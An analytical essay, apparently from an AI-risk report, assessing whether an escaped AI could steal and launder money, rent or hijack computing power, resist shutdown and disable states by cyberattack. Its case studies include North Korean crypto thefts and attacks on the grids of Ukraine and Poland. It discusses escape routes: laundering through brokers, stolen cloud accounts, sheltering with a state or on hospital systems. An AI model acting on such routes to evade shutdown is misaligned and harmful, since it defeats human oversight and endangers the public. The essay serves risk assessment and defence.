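The thieves had automated much of the laundering in advance. Elliptic, another tracing company, told Greig that they used about 12,000 wallets and moved money to a new one every 25 seconds. Its co-founder thought this was ordinary automation supervised by people, and probably not an AI agent. *How North Korea Pulled Off $2 Billion in Crypto Theft in 2025* (Bashir, 2025) gives Chainalysis's estimate that the whole process still takes about 45 days for a typical theft. Within a month of the Bybit theft, the thieves had turned about 86% of the stolen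 ether into bitcoin, but they still had to sell the bitcoin for ordinary money.

The hackers depend on other people to launder what they steal. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese criminal groups for a lump sum or a percentage. Those groups then bear the risk that the coins will be frozen, and they make some of the transfers that observers attribute to North Korea.

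North Korea receives less than the headline figures because brokers take a share. If brokers paid 70 cents on the dollar for the $3.5 billion of Binance money that nobody had frozen, North Korea would get about $2.4 billion, or 38% of what it stole. That would still be an enormous return for one operation.

An AI that wanted ordinary money would face the same problem. It would have to find brokers and trust them not to keep the coins, though they would probably not need to know their customer was an AI.

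### Remote IT workers and their helpers

Thousands of North Korean IT workers have also taken remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. They mostly do the work they are paid for, and their salaries help fund the state.

These jobs also give hackers access to companies. Chainalysis told The Record that workers inside exchanges and other cryptocurrency firms steal information for later attacks or leave backdoors. Some workers steal funds directly. CertiK, for example, attributes a $62 million theft from a project called Munchables to an insider who installed malicious code.

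The scheme depends on helpers in the employers' countries. An American company that thinks it has hired an American will usually send a laptop to an American address. Someone there has to plug it in and leave it running so the worker can log in from abroad and appear to be local. A home or office full of these machines is a *laptop farm*. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* lists laptop farms in the US among the hackers' operations.

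The helpers are easier to catch than the workers because American police can raid a house in the United States but not an office in Pyongyang. In March 2026, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on six people and two organisations over these schemes. An AI could do the programming, and might get through the video interview using a generated face, but it would still need somebody to receive the laptop.

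### Skill and deception

North Korea's hackers are mostly at OC3 to OC4 on RAND's scale, judging by the people, time and money they use. The US Army estimates that the country's cyber units have about 7,000 people, but experts told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, about the size of an OC3 team.

The Ronin theft looks like OC3. Bybit falls between OC3 and OC4, since it required access to a supplier and detailed knowledge of how the victim approved transfers. Drift is nearer to OC4, because the intermediaries deposited millions of dollars, more than the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation, even if the hackers expected to get the money back. Too little is known about Binance to grade it with confidence. Nothing public about any of these thefts points to OC5.

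Most of the break-ins began with deception. At Ronin, a fake recruiter on LinkedIn took a senior engineer through several interviews and then sent a job offer that contained spyware. This gave the thieves four of the nine keys that controlled the money. They needed five to take it, and got the fifth through an old permission that nobody had cancelled. CertiK's report concludes that the main way in has almost always been people and rarely a flaw in code, and Chainalysis also calls deception the main method.

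These hackers can find technical flaws. AppleJeus, the North Korean group that CertiK blames for the Drift theft, has used zero-days in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. But the Ronin, Bybit and Drift thefts did not require a major technical discovery, because the thieves relied on deception to get in.

After deceiving their way into Safe{Wallet}, the Bybit thieves still had to work out how to change the page without anyone noticing. In The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos describes TraderTraitor as expert at learning how a company's systems and staff approve payments. This takes patience and careful reading more than new exploits. An AI that could keep up a false identity for months might therefore be able to steal large sums before it could match the best human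 hackers at finding vulnerabilities.

AI may have helped carry out the 2026 thefts. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM, told The Straits Times that TraderTraitor's new techniques suggest it is making ample use of AI. The totals up to 2025, which are already in the billions of dollars, are therefore a safer guide to what human teams can do without AI.

### What a state provides

North Korea's hackers have advantages that an escaped AI would lack. The state picks talented students, trains them for years and can keep paying them through months without a theft. It also protects them. The US named the Binance thieves within two days but cannot arrest them while they stay in North Korea.

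An AI that stole $6 billion would attract the same investigators, who might trace its payments to the servers it was running on. Police could then seize those servers unless they were in a country willing to protect the AI. Stealing smaller amounts would be safer because it would attract less attention.

CertiK counted 577 incidents in 2025 that were not linked to North Korea, and they cost victims about $1.34 billion. Some may be unrecognised North Korean thefts, and police may yet catch some of the other thieves. Even so, stealing a few million dollars does not seem to require a government's protection.

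All these counts leave out failed attempts. According to CertiK's report, North Korea's hackers begin with crude, disposable malware, so they lose little when a defender finds it. If they fail at fifty companies for each one they rob, an AI that could not risk being noticed fifty times would do worse than they have.

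## Turning stolen money and access into computing power

An AI that has escaped its makers needs computers before almost anything else, because it can't run without them. It could pay for them with stolen money or break into other people's computers. No record of AIs doing this compares with North Korea's record of theft, so most of the evidence comes from expert threat assessments, simplified tests and the prices ordinary customers pay for chips.

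### Routes to computing power

The AI first needs its own weights. Its operator may already have given it access to them, or it may be an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise it has to steal them, which may be the hardest hack in the plan. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

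The table compares the main ways to get hardware.

| Route | Scale | How long it lasts | Human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from large cloud companies | Potentially thousands of GPUs | Until the company closes the account | Someone to pass identity checks, and a vetted business for long contracts |
| Renting from marketplaces that take cryptocurrency | Hundreds of GPUs at one such provider | Until the seller cuts off the customer | Few or none |
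| Buying hardware | Tens to hundreds of GPUs per order | Possibly years | Many, to install, power and maintain it |
| Using stolen accounts | From a few GPUs to a very large number, depending on the victim | Often briefly, because the owner can revoke access | None |
| Hijacking other people's devices | Many machines, each fairly weak | Single machines drop out, but the network can last for years | None |

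Stolen accounts suit an AI whose main skill is hacking. Criminals already use them to mine cryptocurrency and run AI models at other people's expense. Attackers most often get into victims' systems with stolen or misused login details, so OC2 or OC3 attackers could probably do much of this work. Using stolen accounts also leaves the AI with no stolen cryptocurrency to launder. But a laboratory whose computing bill triples overnight will probably investigate, so the AI would have to keep finding new accounts as owners closed the old ones.

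Hardware that the AI owned would last longer because no provider could switch it off remotely. But the AI would need people to rent the building, plug in the machines and fix the cooling when it fails, and those people might steal the chips, call the police or blackmail the AI. With one large site, the AI would have to trust fewer people, but investigators could find it more easily and shut everything down at once. With several small sites, a raid on one would leave the others running, but the AI would need more helpers.

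An AI that hijacks gaming PCs doesn't need helpers, but the PCs are slow, unreliable and different from one another. Researchers have done only limited theoretical work on running AI this way.

The minimum hacking skill needed to get some computing power is close to zero, because some AIs might get the money to buy it without hacking anything. Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with an online following, received a $50,000 donation from the investor Marc Andreessen. It later became a millionaire on paper after a stranger gave it some of a new cryptocurrency token, which it promoted. People probably gave partly because it was a novelty, so a second chatbot might receive less. An AI that already earns money for its operator could also secretly keep a little of it.

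### Tests of self-replication

AISI's benchmark RepliBench has 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. They test whether the AI can obtain weights, computing power and money, copy itself to new machines, and stay on them. Some tasks involve *know-your-customer* checks, in which banks and many cloud companies require new customers to prove their identity.

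In the original results, from early 2025, AI agents could rent machines through a cloud provider's software but failed completely at the identity checks. They also struggled to get past even moderately realistic security.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models on 11 of the evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. The 60% is an average over different tasks, so it does not show whether these models could pass an identity check.

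AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The test versions are also simpler than the real tasks.

These results are now more than a year old. As of late October 2026, AISI had posted no newer replication scores on its blog, but it had reported that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. So the 2025 scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

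### What $2 billion would buy

Suppose an AI steals $2 billion, roughly what North Korea's hackers took in 2025, and loses an assumed 30% of it to brokers and frozen coins. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the late-November rental price of an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, at $2.95 an hour.

- Money left after laundering: $2 billion × 0.7 = $1.4 billion
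- Cost of one GPU for a year: $2.95 × 8,760 hours = about $25,800
- GPUs the AI could run for a year: $1.4 billion ÷ $25,800 = about 54,000

The answer depends heavily on the GPU prices and laundering costs assumed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two other hourly H100 prices from mid-October, $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Prices for the B300, a newer and more powerful Nvidia GPU, vary more. EconoTimes' November figure is $10.85 an hour, while The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports $7.19 from a different index. Laundering could also cost much more than 30%. Under the earlier estimate, North Korea kept only 38% of the $6.36 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026.

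| Change to the example | GPUs for a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 54,000 |
| H100 at $2.74 an hour | 58,000 |
| H100 at $3.53 an hour | 45,000 |
| H100 at $2.95, but the AI keeps only 38% of the money | 29,000 |
| B300 at $7.19 an hour | 22,000 |
| B300 at $10.85 an hour | 15,000 |

Even the lowest of these figures is far more than an AI would need to keep running. Sable keeps running on 2,000 GPUs, which would cost about $52 million a year at the H100 price. Two thefts of $39 million each, the average for North Korea's thefts outside its five largest, would cover that after the same laundering loss.

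A large open-weight model can take up about 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and usually comes in a server with seven others, so one copy of the model would need two servers. The 54,000 GPUs could hold about 3,400 copies, and each copy could work on many tasks at once.

The money could even pay to train a new model. It would buy about 475 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the 246 million that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates were used to train xAI's Grok 4. But the AI would have to rent tens of thousands of connected GPUs for months, which is much harder to hide than renting a few servers.

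Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That is about $2 billion a day, so the AI's whole theft would match one day of their spending. If those companies' AI systems were helping to hunt the AI, they would greatly outnumber it.

### Why money is not the main limit

Someone with enough money to rent GPUs may still find none available. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a market report from China, describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per server, well above the going rate, for a three-month rental in early September but could not find any servers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of GPUs to trying to buy drugs.

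The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that the shortage gave way to a sudden surplus later in the year. Tighter US rules on Chinese access to advanced chips were part of the reason. The Business Times describes Asian data centres looking for American customers to take capacity they had expected to rent to Chinese companies. Those companies still wanted the chips and could pay for them, but the data centres could no longer be sure they would be allowed to serve Chinese customers. So even when chips are plentiful, a buyer may be turned away because of who they are.

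An AI hiding behind a shell company would face some of the same obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia keeps a list of approved buyers, requires some providers to use tracking software, and has told cloud partners to do most of their business with non-Chinese companies. Buyers who get around such restrictions pay much more. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. If an AI had to pay the same markup on rentals, it could rent only about 12,000 GPUs instead of 54,000.

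Large purchases also attract attention. The Chinese AI company Moonshot held private talks about renting at least 8,000 advanced GPUs in Europe, and the press found out. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House had earlier said that Moonshot was using restricted chips in Thailand. A new company with no known owners that tried to rent 54,000 GPUs would probably attract at least as much attention.

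Even moving the AI between computers can expose it, because its files are so large. The program behind WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017, was under 4 megabytes. A large model's weights are roughly 100,000 times bigger. Running them also keeps GPUs busy, which a network's owner can measure.

The AI could reduce all these risks by renting small amounts of computing power in many places under many names. That would work reasonably well for an AI that wanted to survive, but less well for one that wanted to train a successor or run a huge population of copies. Each extra account needs another identity or theft, and a mistake with one might expose others.

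### Whether defenders could contain it

An AI that had found somewhere to run might still not last. It would have to keep earning enough to pay for its servers, and at the H100 price one copy of an 800-gigabyte model would cost about $410,000 a year. Its goals might also drift until it no longer tried to stay free, or its makers might regain control. Some earlier malicious software, such as WannaCry, had a *kill switch*, a way to disable it remotely.

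On the more hopeful view, AIs that survived all this would take over poorly protected computers and come back after each clean-up, but police and cloud companies would keep their numbers roughly stable, much as they do with human cybercriminals today. This depends on defenders keeping up their efforts and on the AIs not improving much faster than the defences.

The worse possibility is that an AI copies itself faster than anyone can remove the copies. To stop it, defenders would need to find every copy, including dormant ones, and get companies and rival governments to act together. The internet has no central switch that could stop an AI everywhere. Some botnets have stayed active for years despite police action, and illegal online markets have reappeared within months of a shutdown.

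These precedents show how hard it is to remove something completely from the internet, but they are weaker evidence about growth. Botnets have survived for years without overwhelming the authorities. To overwhelm the authorities, an AI would need an advantage that botnets lack.

One candidate is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps acquiring skills from its experience. Today, making a much more capable model usually requires a huge training run, which a fugitive AI would find hard to arrange. Continual learning might remove that need. The AI could use its new skills to gain more computers, use those computers to learn more, and repeat.

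AI companies could use the same method, though, with far more hardware and without having to hide. The fugitive AI would gain an advantage only if the companies were slow to use their improved systems for defence. They might be slow, because a responsible company has to test a defensive AI before giving it access to a power grid, while the fugitive can take more risks. The companies' extra GPUs would also matter less if continual learning needs little hardware.

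An article in Just Security points out that AI systems built for hacking would be especially likely to have the abilities needed to resist shutdown. A government that builds one to break into well-defended networks and stay there would also get an AI that is good at hiding from its owners. Early versions might fail before doing much damage. But later ones may become able to support themselves with little warning, and there may not be much time after that to stop them.

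### Shelter from a state

The other candidate is a government that protects the AI. Criminals in Myanmar run large scam centres and share the profits with local militias, who leave them alone in return. A rogue AI could make a similar deal in a country with a weak government, paying officials or an armed group to protect its data centre. It might gain influence over them as they came to depend on the money.

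A stronger state could offer more, including chips, legal protection and an army that deters attack, but it would also have more to lose if the AI turned on it or other governments threatened it for sheltering the AI. North Korea is a more plausible host than most because it already depends on stolen cryptocurrency and has fewer foreign relationships to damage.

Besides hacking, such a deal would require the AI to negotiate with people who had good reason to distrust it, or to pretend convincingly to be a human gang. It would also have to stop major powers from hacking it or copying it for themselves. An AI at OC3 might manage the thefts but not the diplomacy. Even if it succeeded, its human hosts could shut it down whenever the arrangement stopped being worthwhile to them.

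An AI might also protect itself by running on a hospital's computers, so that nobody could shut it down without endangering patients. This would give it some power over the people responsible for those patients, but they could move the patients or build replacement systems. The protection may last only a few weeks.

An AI can use computing power for things that matter more in a takeover, such as weapons research or a campaign to win political allies, but computing power alone gives it very little power over people. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese technology company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-east Asia. That is nearly twice as many as in the $2 billion example, but the governments of the countries where those GPUs run can still shut them down.

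## The largest disruptions that state cyberattacks have caused

A government can shut down a rogue AI's data centre only if enough of the country's power companies, phone networks and armed forces still work. State hackers have attacked all of these, sometimes during a war and after months or years of preparation. The disruption they caused gives a rough idea of how much more an AI would have to do to disable human opposition by hacking alone.

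### The strongest known cases

The table covers the largest well-documented attacks, plus a 2026 blackout whose cause is disputed. Most of the NotPetya figures come from Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). The Polish figures come mainly from the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. Few of these attacks have a reliable public cost estimate.

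| Case | People or machines affected | Duration | Cost | Preparation | How service came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Gradual damage over months | Unknown | Years | Iran replaced the centrifuges |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Unknown | At least 6 months | Crews closed the breakers by hand |
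| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv | Just over an hour | Unknown | Months | Engineers switched to manual control |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies in Ukraine and their networks abroad | Days to weeks | About $10 billion | About 6 months | Companies rebuilt their computers |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | Up to several weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Viasat shipped new modems |
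| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile customers | About a week | About $95 million in lost revenue | At least 7 months | Kyivstar rebuilt its network systems |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants | A short stoppage at one plant | Unknown | Up to 9 months | Plant staff restarted the equipment |
| Caracas, January 2026 (cause disputed) | Most of the city | Minutes, or 3 days in some areas | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

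Less skilled attacks sometimes caused more disruption. Stuxnet, the clearest example of an OC5 operation in the table, broke about 1,000 machines. The Kyivstar attack affected the most people and NotPetya cost the most money, but both mainly erased data and were probably closer to OC4.

NotPetya spread so far because its makers, Russian military hackers, first broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. This was a common-mode failure, like the altered web page in the Bybit theft, but it affected a whole economy. The shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc in Ukraine, and NotPetya spread abroad through the program's link to Maersk's wider network. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says Maersk was at a standstill for one week.

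The Polish attack came during snowstorms, just before New Year's Eve. The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The attackers also spent months inside the network of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. They then launched data-wiping malware there, but security software blocked it.

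They had more success at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that they got in through a private mobile network that connected equipment at different sites. Security Affairs' *Hackers Cross From IT to OT Through a Private APN in Poland* reports that they studied the plant for about a week, then stopped its controllers and set a password to lock the operators out. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. But The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026) reports that staff began restoring the plant while the intruders were still in its network, and that no customer lost heat or electricity.

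Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, as American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* cites a New York Times account in which US officials say that cyberattacks cut the power and disrupted air defence radars. CyberScoop notes that neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command has confirmed that hackers caused the outage. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage at three or more substations. That damage might explain why some neighbourhoods near the military base had no power for three days, while most of the city lost it for minutes.

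If the officials are right, the hackers only had to keep the city dark long enough for helicopters to arrive. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) also describes Venezuela's grid as exceptionally fragile, which made it an easy target. An AI without an army would have no troops to send in during a blackout.

### Why hackers rarely break machines

Suppose a hacker wants to wreck a turbine at one power station. Entering the station's network may be the easiest part.

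The hacker first has to learn how the particular station works, because its controllers, wiring and settings may differ from those of other stations. Small differences mattered in the Polish attack. At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to one make of controller with its factory password and installed corrupted software that made it restart endlessly. They needed other methods for other makes. Where a farm had changed the password on its operators' computer, the attackers failed to guess it, and the computer survived. An update can also fix the flaw the hacker planned to use, so the hacker has to keep the plan up to date until the day of the attack.

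The hacker then has to get past safeguards that no software controls. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure forces it open, whatever the computers are doing. Engineers often fit such devices where a bad command could cause an explosion. Even a hacker who controls every computer at a well-designed plant may be unable to put it in a dangerous state.

Software can still cause physical damage where a machine has no safe way to stop. In 2024, a cargo ship lost propulsion and knocked down a bridge in Baltimore that will cost $4 billion to $5 billion to replace. That was an accident, but a hacker who could stop a ship's engines at the right moment might do the same. Aircraft and some military systems have a similar weakness.

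The need to test an attack beforehand is another obstacle. Stuxnet's developers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges to learn what would break them. Hackers who experiment on the target instead may be detected, as happened when the TRITON malware accidentally shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant. An AI could practise on simulations, but these would help only if they matched the real equipment, including its wear and any undocumented repairs. The AI would need a building and workers if it wanted to buy a turbine and destroy it in a test.

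The disruption from a cyberattack lasts only until workers restore service. In Ukraine in 2015, hackers cut power by opening breakers remotely, and workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A utility that no longer has manual controls, or staff who know how to use them, would recover more slowly. Hackers can also damage the controllers to delay repairs, as they did in Poland.

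### Four kinds of large attack

These obstacles suggest a rough order of difficulty for the kinds of attack that a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) might attempt. The table lists them from easiest to hardest.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Mass data-wiping | Erases data on as many computers as possible | Getting into enough computers before defenders react |
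| Collapse of one sector | Erases and falsifies data across an industry such as banking | Finding what the industry depends on and staying hidden in many companies |
| Temporary physical disruption | Stops power stations, trains or factories by erasing their control software | Reaching many OT networks and disrupting them together |
| Permanent physical damage | Makes equipment destroy itself | Mechanical safeguards, engineering knowledge and physical testing |

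Mass data-wiping is easiest because the same code can work on millions of similar computers, and the attacker may not care which ones it hits. To bring down a sector, the attacker has to choose targets carefully. If the attacker corrupts one bank's records, for example, the bank may restore them from a backup, so the attacker may also have to corrupt the backups and other banks' records.

Stopping physical equipment is even harder because the attacker has to reach the operational technology (OT) that controls it, but only 16% of organisations in a 2024 SANS Institute survey had air-gapped their OT. Recovery can take weeks because engineers may have to visit and reprogram each controller, whereas an office can restore many computers at once from backups.

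AI would probably help least with causing permanent damage. Thousands of copies of an AI could study thousands of networks, but they could not keep a mechanical relief valve shut by hacking. A HACCA might instead hijack commercial drones and fly them into a grid's large transformers, which are scarce and slow to replace. This is probably further off than the other attacks, because the HACCA would have to learn to steer many kinds of machine.

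The order is also meant to run from least to most damaging, but the historical cases don't fit that very well. NotPetya, in the easiest category, caused about $10 billion in damage, while Stuxnet, in the hardest, only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. The order makes more sense for attacks of similar breadth. Destroying every transformer in a country would be far worse than wiping every office computer, but nobody has come close to doing either.

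### How much larger a catastrophic grid attack would be

The research organisation GovAI's report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any known cyberattack on a grid has caused.

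The 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar answer.

- Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers × 6 hours = at most 1.35 million customer-hours
- GovAI's scenario: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours
- Ratio: about 12,000

Counting everyone in each Ukrainian household would make the ratio somewhat smaller, but accounting for the customers who got their power back early would make it larger.

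The report examines two ways to cause such a blackout. The attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or could start a cascading failure, in which the loss of some lines or power stations overloads others, and then keep the grid from recovering. The main limit on both plans is *operational capacity*, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. No single technical step explains why nobody has carried out either plan. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, also considers a large-scale attack on the grid extremely difficult.

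On RAND's scale, if each of 100 targets needed its own OC4 operation, the attack would take 10,000 people working for a year and cost $1 billion. Shared software and passwords would reduce the work, but having to strike every target at once would add to it. A top cyber power on that scale can run 100 OC4 operations a year, so it could perhaps carry out the attack by giving up most of its other hacking. GovAI also thinks that top-tier states may already have the capacity.

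Many copies of an AI could do that work, so GovAI's findings suggest that limiting AI to human-level hacking ability would not rule out a blackout of this size.

GovAI nevertheless advises against using the $100 billion scenario to decide when AI companies should adopt costly safeguards against it. An AI that could help unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other fields. The risk from top-tier states might not change much, because fear of retaliation already holds them back. GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks, which look much easier, may be a more useful warning level.

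### Computer worms and the exploits they need

A *worm*, malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, could cause widespread damage with much less tailoring than an attack on a grid. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is finding an *elite exploit*, their term for a way to take full control of a very common kind of computer remotely, without its user clicking on anything.

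Halstead and Righetti's main evidence comes from 2017. America's National Security Agency (NSA) had an elite exploit called EternalBlue, which reportedly took its analysts nearly a year to find and develop. About 400 million machines were vulnerable to it before Microsoft released a fix in March. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm in May, and Russia used it in NotPetya in June. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the records that Halstead and Righetti examined.

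The rest of the work was probably easier, though it still took skill. Software that wipes or locks a computer now sells for around $1,000. But any hacker could have used EternalBlue after it leaked, and states built both of the destructive worms that followed. WannaCry also contained serious mistakes, including the kill switch that a researcher triggered after seven hours.

Both worms could have done much more harm. NotPetya did not spread between networks over the open internet, so it mostly hit organisations that used M.E.Doc. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms might have cost about $100 billion. That is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, but the damage could still be severe for hospitals and other victims that cannot wait for repairs.

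They also surveyed a small group of security experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events. They asked respondents to imagine that freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers each develop an elite exploit alone in three months. The median respondent thought this would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026. Estimates of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so these figures indicate little more than the rough size of the risk.

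The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

AI might also make elite exploits less important. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory worm that runs an AI model on the computers it takes over and uses it to work out a new attack for each target. Such a worm would not need a single flaw shared by hundreds of millions of machines, and one patch would not stop it. But while NotPetya could spread through an office full of ordinary PCs, an AI worm would need some machines powerful enough to run the model. It might have to direct its attacks from a few such machines, which defenders could look for.

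### Whether the record is low because states hold back

In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Halstead says that the damage from past cyberattacks doesn't seem very large overall. One could object that states have never tried to cause as much damage as they could. A government that blacked out New York would expect retaliation and would lose access that its spies might want for years. The damage might even reach its own companies, as it did when NotPetya hit several Russian ones, including the oil company Rosneft.

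This objection is partly right. The NSA used EternalBlue to spy for at least five years and chose not to build a worm that could have attacked hundreds of millions of computers. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. Restraint could explain this too, since several hostile states have skilled hackers. It could also explain why NotPetya's makers limited how it spread.

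Russia's conduct in Ukraine since 2022 is a better test, because most of these reasons for restraint were much weaker. Russia was already fighting a war, and it launched more destructive malware on the day of the invasion than the other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. It may have wanted to capture a working power grid at first, but by October 2022 it was bombing power stations.

Russia's hackers also kept trying to cause disruption. In April 2022 they attacked a Ukrainian energy company with software designed to cut the power, but defenders stopped them. Ukrainian officials said the attack would have left about two million people without electricity if it had succeeded. The attack on Viasat disrupted military communications at the start of the invasion, but Ukrainian forces soon switched to other equipment. Missiles, shells and drones did far more damage than hacking throughout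 the war. Fear of escalation cannot explain this difference, because Russia was willing to destroy the same targets with explosives.

Another attacker might have disrupted Ukraine more than Russia did. Ukraine had years of practice and a lot of help from allied governments and technology companies, while Russia had too few hackers for a long campaign and coordinated them poorly with its army. An AI running thousands of copies of itself would not have the same staff shortage. Russia may also have saved some of its hackers for spying because missiles were a more reliable way to destroy a power station. An AI without missiles might put more effort into cyber sabotage than Russia did.

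Secrecy could hide some successes too. The Record reports that when the turbine stopped at the smaller Polish plant, its operators first blamed a contractor's mistake, and investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened. Other small acts of sabotage may still pass for accidents. A blackout affecting millions of people is much harder to miss, though people can be wrong about its cause. Maduro blamed the United States for a huge Venezuelan blackout in 2019, but RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that most experts blamed decaying equipment and a fire.

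Retaliation might deter an AI less than it deters a state, since an AI has no cities to defend. But the AI would still lose access to the systems it had hacked when defenders discovered it, and a blackout could cut power to its own servers. Mechanical safeguards and repair crews would also limit the damage, even if the AI showed no restraint.

Even if states have held back a great deal, their cyberattacks would still fall far short of disabling human opposition. Suppose states could already cause the blackout in GovAI's scenario but have chosen not to. They would then be about 10,000 times more capable than the record of grid attacks suggests. But more than two-thirds of Americans and the rest of the world would still have electricity, and the Americans who lost it would get it back in about a week.

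## Whether cyberattacks alone can coerce or defeat a state

A week-long blackout could still decide a conflict if the government gave in to get the power back, or if an enemy army arrived while the power was off. *Coercion* means making an opponent give in although it could keep fighting, while defeating an opponent means taking away its ability to fight. Many scholars doubt that hacking can do either without other kinds of force. But they were thinking of human attackers, so some of their reasons may not apply to an AI.

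### Why temporary damage rarely wins

Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) defines an act of war by three conditions: it must be violent or at least potentially lethal, it must be a means of making the enemy do something, and it must serve a political purpose. Rid argued that no cyberattack had met all three, and that the known ones were sabotage, spying or subversion.

Erik Gartzke objected in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that if hacking could do everything that armies do, it would hardly matter whether anyone called it war. The label also matters little for an AI takeover, because what matters is whether people permanently lose control.

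Gartzke instead asks whether hacking can do what armies do. An army can hurt an enemy until it gives in, or it can take what it wants by force. He argues that hacking is bad at both, mainly because most of the damage is temporary. A government that expects its electricity back within days has little reason to surrender, and surrendering would not recover what it has already lost.

Temporary damage can still help an attacker who uses the time well. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 to weaken the US Navy for long enough to seize oil fields in South-east Asia and fortify the western Pacific. Gartzke imagines the same attack with bombs that could disable ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. It would have started a war without delaying the American response much, so it would have made sense only as the start of an invasion of the American mainland. He thinks cyberattacks have the same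 weakness, so they are most useful to states that already have the forces to exploit them, usually strong states attacking weak ones.

Threatening a cyberattack is difficult because proving that the threat is real can help the victim prevent the attack. Suppose a foreign power can switch off America's military radios. If it only says so, the United States may think it is bluffing. If it proves it by switching some off, engineers will look for the flaw and fix it. Gartzke calls such abilities "use and lose". By contrast, the United States could reveal its stealth aircraft without making them much less useful, because other countries were slow to find a way to detect them. If the attackers are anonymous, their victims also don't know whom to give in to, or whether the person making the demands carried out the attack.

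Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) also concludes that hacking has limited value as an independent tool of coercion. For a threat to work, the victim has to understand it, believe it, expect to lose less by giving in than by refusing, and trust the attacker to stop afterwards. Hacking is well suited to few of the six strategies Borghard and Lonergan consider: wearing down the enemy's forces, preventing it from achieving its aims, cutting off its leaders, intimidating it, punishing its civilians, and gradually raising the danger.

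### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

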